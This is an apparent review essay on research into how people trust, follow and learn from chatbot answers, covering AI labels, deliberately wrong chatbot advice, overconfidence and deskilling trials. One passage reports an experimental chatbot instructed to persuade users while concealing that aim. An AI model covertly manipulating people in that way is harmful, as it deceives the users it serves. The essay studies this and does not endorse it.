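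Participants were less confident when a reply began "I am not sure". In a simulation where the chatbot used such phrases only when its internal probability was low, people's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers more closely. This is some evidence that the way chatbots present answers misleads people, beyond the effect of their own lack of knowledge. But participants' own choices among the exam answers did not become more accurate, presumably because a warning that the model is unsure doesn't supply the right answer.

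How much people overrate the answers depends on the questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from near-guessing to near-certainty, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. A current model makes far fewer mistakes on everyday questions, so the same level of trust in its answers would be less misplaced. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

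### Why easy reading convinces

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. The classic evidence comes from repetition. In a 1977 experiment that *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes, students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to repeated statements than to those they saw once, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. A well-written sentence might seem truer for the same reason even when it is new, but an experiment on repetition doesn't establish that.

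Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to be some evidence of competence, because it took education and effort to produce, but that chatbots now produce it with almost no effort. They asked 81 people without expert knowledge to rate short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, from 0 for completely fabricated to 10 for completely factual. Some summaries were made up in the same scholarly style, including one about an emperor of a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Readers saw each summary on its own, under a "Made with AI" banner, or beside a panel showing how many of its claims sources supported.

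| What readers saw | Invented summaries | True summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers who saw only the text could not tell fact from fabrication. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". Their conclusion is less secure because, as the table shows, all the true summaries in the text-only condition were about quantum computing, which laypeople may find harder to believe than tea or silk. The topics were reversed under the banner, so its apparent benefit may also come from the choice of topics. The panel made a much larger difference, but the researchers had ensured that it was always correct. In a separate test, an automatic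 version of the evidence score sometimes gave high marks to popular misconceptions.

Readers who know a subject can check fluent prose against what they know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.5 discuss questions about science, logic and probability with psychology students, and told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong. The students first discussed questions they had felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was arguing for the right answer and 57% if it was arguing for a wrong one. On the questions they had felt least sure about, the model was not significantly more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

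The researchers had not originally planned to compare first conversations, so the comparison needs repeating. If the result holds up, people can resist a false argument when they know something about the subject, though more than half of these students still gave up a correct answer. Anna mostly asks ChatGPT about things she doesn't know, so she is closer to the students who had been guessing.

### Telling people that a machine wrote it

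In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling readers that an AI wrote a message weakens its influence. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference to this rise or to how accurate people thought the message was.

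About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether a label would help readers reject a false message, which is what Anna would need a label to do.

Labelling a chatbot as AI may also make little difference because people already know what it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 and argued for one side. The experiment took place in July 2026, just before a European Union rule began requiring providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with one. Even in the group without a label, 98 to 99% of people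 knew they had been talking to an AI.

A third group saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and to conceal that aim. Their attitudes moved only 6.3 points. A chatbot therefore seems to gain little influence when people don't know the source, but it can gain a good deal when they don't know its purpose. The disclosure revealed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so we can't tell which of these reduced the chatbot's influence.

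Anna's questions about rice involve no campaign, so there may be no hidden purpose to reveal. She would probably benefit most from being told when an answer is a guess, as she was in the "I am not sure" replies. General warnings about a chatbot's faults look less promising. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, participants trusted a chatbot slightly less when warned that it tended to flatter its users, but the warnings had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A plain AI label was no different from no label.

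Labels can still change how people regard a text. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an "AI-generated" label made people rate news headlines as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true and even when a person had written them. Such a label does not help people tell true headlines from false ones, because it lowers belief in both. In another experiment the paper describes, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they rated them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this effect.

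The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have had especially little effect on their own messages because those relied on evidence and logic, and that more personal appeals might lose more of their persuasiveness.

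### From one session to daily use

Researchers who assign labels or explanation lengths at random can tell what caused a difference during the session, but it is harder to tell what the same people would do at home. The experiments may make people look more careful than they are, because being asked "Is this true?" gives them a reason to be on guard. Anna has no such prompt when she reads about rice after dinner. The experiments may also make people look worse than they are, because participants have little at stake and often can't look anything up. Anna could check the leaflet in her father's packet of ibuprofen and has a strong reason to do so.

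In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a session, and tired participants increasingly called everything fake. We can infer little from this about people who read only one answer a night.

Many of these participants came from student pools or from websites that pay study participants, and some paid participants may not be making the judgements themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the responses to a paid survey. The raters may have been wrong about some responses, and participants have less reason to consult a chatbot when moving a slider than when writing a paragraph. Still, an experiment on unaided judgement is less useful if some participants have help.

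An experiment that tests people only once has no earlier score to compare with, so even a poor result can't show that using chatbots has made anyone's judgement worse.

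## Single-session experiments on following chatbot advice and on confidence

Researchers have tested how readily people adopt a chatbot's answers by letting them consult one freely while secretly controlling whether it is right. Shaw and Nave (2026) report three such experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

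### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Each participant tried seven puzzles. Most participants had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. It had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way.

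In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

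The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot would have done so without it. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure because it accounts for the mistakes people make unaided. But that average includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect when they did open it was probably larger. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit solved 80.0% of the puzzles when it was set to give correct answers and 20.4% when it was set to give wrong ones.

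### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person might leave a sum to a calculator but still directs the reasoning, because people who surrender hand over the judgement itself. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people do this "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The term therefore covers deference, but also suggests that people mistake the chatbot's judgement for their own.

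The researchers measured surrender on puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. People adopted that answer, which counted as surrender, in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7.1%.

This method uses people's answers to infer how they thought. It counts someone as having surrendered even if she worked through the chatbot's wrong explanation and found it convincing, and it misses anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation. The experiments also didn't test whether people later mistook the chatbot's answers for their own ideas. They are good evidence that wrong advice misleads people, but weaker evidence that people don't notice they have handed over a decision.

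People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored well on a two-minute reasoning test followed it less often. The second result fits the idea that surrender involves a lack of scrutiny, since people who reason well are more likely to find an error if they look for one.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more often than the others. Those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to be right, well above the 46.9% accuracy of people working alone without the limit, but only 12.1% when it was set to be wrong.

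In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still did worse when the chatbot was set to be wrong, solving 45.5% of the puzzles compared with 64.2% without the chatbot.

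Participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The feedback also let participants discover that the chatbot was often wrong. Anna rarely gets such feedback when, for example, ChatGPT misinforms her about a vaccine.

### When following advice pays

In round numbers, right advice added 25 percentage points to accuracy in the first experiment and wrong advice cost 15. If a chatbot is right a proportion *p* of the time, the average change in accuracy is

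25*p* − 15(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* is above 15/40, or 37.5%. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone.

The same calculation works for any group:

break-even = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice).

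| Participants | Alone | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even points for the third experiment are rougher because each participant did only one puzzle alone. They suggest that people who do well by themselves need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it. In the extreme case, someone who adopts every answer is exactly as accurate as the chatbot, so her break-even point is her own unaided accuracy. If Anna can judge 60% of vaccine stories correctly by herself, always deferring to ChatGPT will raise her average if it is right about more than 60% of them.

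A current model easily passes that test on most everyday questions, so deference can be reasonable, as Shaw and Nave accept. But an average gives every mistake the same weight, and a wrong answer about Anna's father's ibuprofen could do far more harm than several wrong answers about films. She may also not know when she has moved from a subject where ChatGPT is reliable to one where it isn't.

Doubt would help a user notice wrong advice, but participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, those with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for those without it. Their average accuracy was also about 5 points higher, which justified part of the difference in confidence. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. With the chatbot available, their ratings averaged about 82, with no significant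 difference between puzzles on which it was set to be right and those on which it was set to be wrong. They solved 74.4% of the first kind and 37.7% of the second, so they were overconfident by about 8 points when the advice was right and by about 45 points when it was wrong. They were still more likely to be right when they felt surer.

### Better scores and the same overestimate

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people know how well they have done with a chatbot's help. In their first experiment, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who solved the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

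The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology published an account of this work titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second experiment doesn't support that claim. It included a group without AI, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
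| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. ChatGPT raised the scores and the estimates by about the same amount. In the first experiment, a statistical model had shown more overestimation with AI, but the comparison group came from the earlier study and had been asked a differently worded question.

Other answers from the first experiment suggest that participants overestimated their scores mostly because they overrated ChatGPT, not their own ability. Before starting, they guessed that they would solve an average of 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. Afterwards they guessed 11.61, so the session, which took 42 minutes on average, left their opinion of their own ability almost unchanged. They also thought that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65. About 59% of them described relying on it heavily,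 often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Anyone who did that and believed ChatGPT would get nearly 18 problems right would expect a high score.

People with more technical knowledge of AI judged their own scores slightly less accurately. This correlation was weak and can't show that the knowledge caused the misjudgement, so Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstates the result in the Helsinki institute's account by saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Another limitation, which Dolan (2025) points out in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, is that participants had to use ChatGPT on every problem, whereas people at home choose when to use it.

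### Saying "I don't know"

Good judgement includes knowing when not to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

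In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines. When they were not paid for accuracy, people declined 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it.

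Across the experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have led some of them to wrong answers on questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as on ones they would have left blank. One experiment also measured confidence. Unpaid participants without AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy overall. Those with AI were 76% confident and got 10% right.

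The researchers then paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. They had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of this payment on people's willingness to decline, but the results did not support this. When every question came with a reminder of the payment, the payment raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Paid participants also consulted the model less often and got more answers right.

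The drop in "I don't know" answers could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was nearly always wrong, but whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. If a friend who has just watched the film tells Anna what colour the uniform was, she no longer has much reason to say "I don't know", even if the friend misremembers. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. The experiments had no group that received answers from a person or a website, so they can't show that chatbots have a special effect.

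Quattrociocchi and his co-authors interpret the results as epistemia, in which a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. That is possible, but people might also have answered because they trusted the model, or because committing to an answer seemed less risky once they had advice. The researchers list these alternatives and leave testing them to later work. They also haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

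Other research has found that people use advice too little. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice from other people, which is less than they should. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people likewise made less use of good advice than they could have. The findings may differ partly because people in such studies usually start with an opinion of their own. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, the wrong advice matched most people's first thought, and few people remember a detail like the colour of a uniform in a film. Neither set of experiments shows how readily people give up a considered opinion when a chatbot contradicts it.

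### Confidence after taking advice

Many things people ask chatbots for, such as a party plan, have no single right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a GPT-4 plan for each. The researchers had deliberately removed a key step from each plan. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each task.

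In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see the advice. Those with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI tended to ask for it. Afterwards, confidence in the AI rose among people who had asked, and self-confidence rose among people who had declined. Because these changes might reflect the kind of person who asks rather than the advice itself, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people saw the advice in the second experiment. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

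The question about self-confidence was "How confident were you in planning this event?" Someone who received a ready-made plan can truthfully say she felt confident without believing that she could plan the next party better by herself. Higher ratings may therefore reflect how the task felt with help, so they don't show that people overrate their own ability.

In 2015, before chatbots became common, the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had searched the internet for explanations then rated their ability to explain unrelated things more highly than people who had not searched. The usual interpretation is that people confuse information they can find on the internet with what they know themselves, just as they can confuse a partner's knowledge with their own.

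The general finding has held up fairly well. Colombatto and colleagues cite later studies by Dunn and colleagues (2021) and Eliseev and Marsh (2023) in which relying on the internet also inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer in which other kinds of outside help made people overconfident too. These studies don't establish whether chatbots have the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the risk is greater with chatbots, because a search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot gives one decisive answer. But the effect could also be weaker, because a chatbot's reply looks like someone else's words, so it may be harder to mistake for one's own knowledge.

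### What one session can show about self-trust

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment did not rate their unaided ability any higher after using ChatGPT. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and every group scored higher than it had predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points out of six, and people who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53 points, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The two studies are evidence against a large, immediate rise in self-trust, but they don't rule out a smaller rise, or opposite changes in different people that cancel out in the average.

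Self-trust also includes a willingness to rely on oneself, as some philosophers stress. Researchers can observe that willingness in a single session by counting how often people consult a chatbot or reject its advice. Shaw and Nave's participants relied on the chatbot for many puzzles, but there was no earlier session for comparison, so we can't tell whether they had once been more willing to work things out alone.

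A short session helps to separate the effects of being misled from those of losing a skill through lack of practice. Fernandes and colleagues' participants spent less than an hour on their task, which is too little time for a skill to fade. When wrong advice lowers people's accuracy during such a session, it probably does so by misleading them. The participants also rejected wrong advice twice as often when payment gave them a reason to look for it and feedback showed them the results, which suggests that they hadn't lost the ability to catch errors.

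Shaw and Nave describe their experiments as a "snapshot" and don't claim to know whether trust in a chatbot grows or shrinks with experience. Either could have happened to Anna, who has asked ChatGPT questions every evening for years. She may have caught it in several mistakes and learned to check what it tells her about medicines, or a long run of good answers may have persuaded her that checking is a waste of time. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, conclude from other evidence that handing thinking over to AI can keep people from learning skills and weaken the ones they have, depending on how they use it. They also suggest that basic cognitive abilities may be more resilient. If so, Anna could get worse at checking a story about a vaccine, which is a learned skill, while her memory and ability to reason stay much the same.

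## Experiments that take the chatbot away

Testing Anna without ChatGPT is the direct way to find out whether years of asking it have made her worse at judging stories about vaccines. Several teams have run short versions of this test. They randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then give both groups the same problems to solve alone.

Most of the trials lack a comparable test beforehand, so a lower score in the AI group could mean either that people got worse or that they missed an improvement the other group made. Suppose both groups start by solving 60% of the problems. If the AI group still solves 60% after practice and the other group solves 75%, the AI group is 15 points behind only because it didn't improve. The gap would be the same if the AI group fell to 45% and the other group stayed at 60%, but then the AI group would have got worse.

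### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

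On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the group without AI solved 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the other group. But the groups were no longer comparable by then, because the researchers had excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. An AI user who couldn't add fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The group without AI therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group probably kept most of its own.

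The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems unaided, and the researchers based the exclusions on those. They excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples that vanished before the final problems, in case the sudden change on the screen was itself distracting. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%, a gap of 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment. That gap was statistically significant, but the difference in how often the groups skipped problems was not.

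The third experiment tested 201 people on reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question presented two short texts, and most asked how one writer would respond to the other. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 and the other without it, then both answered three alone. The AI group got 76% of those three right, compared with 89% for the other group.

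| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. Extra skipping accounts for about half of the AI group's shortfall in each experiment, and extra mistakes account for the rest. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted answers given within five seconds as skipped, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

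### People who asked for the answer

After the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. This difference does not prove that asking for answers harms performance or that asking for hints is safe.

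The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant at all are a reason for caution. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Neither group used AI, so it is unlikely to explain the 12-point difference. A more likely explanation is that people who ignore an assistant that would do the work for them are keener on fractions, or better at them. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been less keen to begin with, and might have done worse than average even without a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, but those are a weak test of how someone will cope with harder ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not establish cause.

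Random assignment still allows a rougher estimate of the assistant's effect on the people who used it. If having an assistant available made no difference to the 12% who ignored it, the whole six-point effect must come from the other 88%, for an average of 6 ÷ 0.88, or about 7 points. That is well below the 12 points by which people who asked for answers trailed the group without AI. But the 7-point average combines people who wanted answers with people who wanted hints. To separate the effects of answers and hints, a researcher would have to assign them at random.

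### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give away answers, and a third had a tutoring version. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with the solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

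Practice scores rose by 48% with the plain version and 127% with the tutoring version. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The gap was a little over 5 points, since pupils without a chatbot averaged only about 32 out of 100. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well on the exam as those without a chatbot, despite their much higher practice scores.

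The plain version could have harmed pupils in two ways. It may have taught them false methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Or pupils may have copied its answers and missed the practice. The tutoring version guarded against both problems, because it had the correct solutions and withheld them from pupils. Its better results therefore can't show which problem mattered.

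*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper, describes a more direct test of whether the chatbot's errors misled pupils. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so misled pupils should have done worst in the exam on the kinds of problem the chatbot tended to get wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered their practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Pupils also seemed no better at catching its arithmetic errors than its reasoning errors, although they knew arithmetic fairly well. Most of their conversations included a request for just the answer or a pasted question. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and that lost practice caused most of the harm.

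The evidence favours that conclusion but does not settle it. The chatbot's arithmetic errors were associated with somewhat lower exam scores, but the association was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the same analysis, the estimated harm on problems that the chatbot always got right was 3.5 points, also not distinguishable from zero.

The pupils misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain version did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better than they would have without it. This is better evidence about self-trust than most single-session experiments provide, because the pupils were assessing an exam they had taken alone. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, notes that the trial covered one subject in one school when chatbots were a novelty,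 and measured only short-term results.

### Learning a new skill at work

Adults with some expertise can miss out on learning too. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce complete and correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

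Developers who used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, and a summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned by having to fix them. Unlike the Turkish pupils, the developers who used the assistant seem to have had some idea of what they had missed, since the group without it reported learning more.

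The assistant did not make its users significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns of use. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Two people who also had it write the code, but then asked questions until they understood the code, averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Because these groups had only two to seven people, who chose their own approach, the figures are suggestions for further experiments. They are also open to the same objection as the comparison between answers and hints in the fraction experiment.

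In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Without such checks, a trial may be comparing people who use AI openly with people who use it secretly.

### A surprise test after 45 days

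In all three of those studies, the final test followed within minutes. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* tested students after 45 days. He asked 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others could use search engines, textbooks and course notes. He later invited them back without telling them why and gave them a multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%.

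Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though about equal numbers dropped out of each group. Barcaui did not monitor whether the students without ChatGPT obeyed the ban. If some of them used it, the true effect may be larger than the one he measured. A more serious problem is that each student prepared a talk on one topic but the test covered all the topics, so it is unclear how much of the test was on material a given student had studied.

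The ChatGPT group also spent less time studying, 3.2 hours on average compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the difference in scores fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. Part of the difference may therefore come from studying less. But students chose how long to study, so the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of studying less from the effect of using ChatGPT.

In the paper's curves, the ChatGPT group forgets faster. But Barcaui drew them by assuming that both groups knew everything on the first day, and he didn't test anyone then. So the students who used ChatGPT may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place.

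### Recording the brain

The most famous study of this kind is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had 54 people write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, cite the study as evidence that people engage less with a task when AI helps and feel less ownership of the result.

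Weaker connectivity during assisted writing doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability, because people who get help with an essay have less to do. Only the study's fourth session bears on lasting harm. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written alone used ChatGPT. Just 18 people took part, split between the two groups. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a "cognitive debt" built up over the earlier sessions.

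Eighteen people are too few to support that interpretation. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people they might be compared with had already done so three times. That extra practice could explain a difference between them without any debt. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedures. Liu and colleagues also list the study among earlier work limited by small samples.

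### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use an ordinary ChatGPT account, and the rest had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. On a test without any aids, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 6.3 percentage points (0.25 standard deviations) higher. On a longer test a week later, they were still ahead, by 0.27 standard deviations.

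The students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules more often during the test, even with two supervisors in each room, so cheating may explain some of their advantage in the first result. That part of the advantage would still be an effect of AI, but it would not show that the students had learned more.

In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors and with no help. Scores improved by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with no help. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not statistically significant.

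These trials differ from the discouraging ones in several ways. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial mostly used ChatGPT to understand the subject (about 44% used it to explain difficult concepts and 16% to draft answers), whereas the Turkish pupils mostly asked for solutions. The American students also had a fixed amount of time and did not work any less, but they spent 10% less of it on drafting and more on reading and searching. Barcaui's students had two weeks to use as they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped early. Money may matter too, because each correct answer earned the American students a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, while Liu's participants were paid the same however well they did.

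The results also depend on the comparison group. Almost any decent explanation of a mathematics problem should look good compared with no help at all. Liu's participants who worked without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they were already getting some teaching. Contractor and Reyes point out that many trials test specially designed tutors, and that others compare AI with strong alternatives such as feedback from a professional editor. Neither kind of trial provides much evidence about what happens when a student opens an ordinary chatbot instead of a book.

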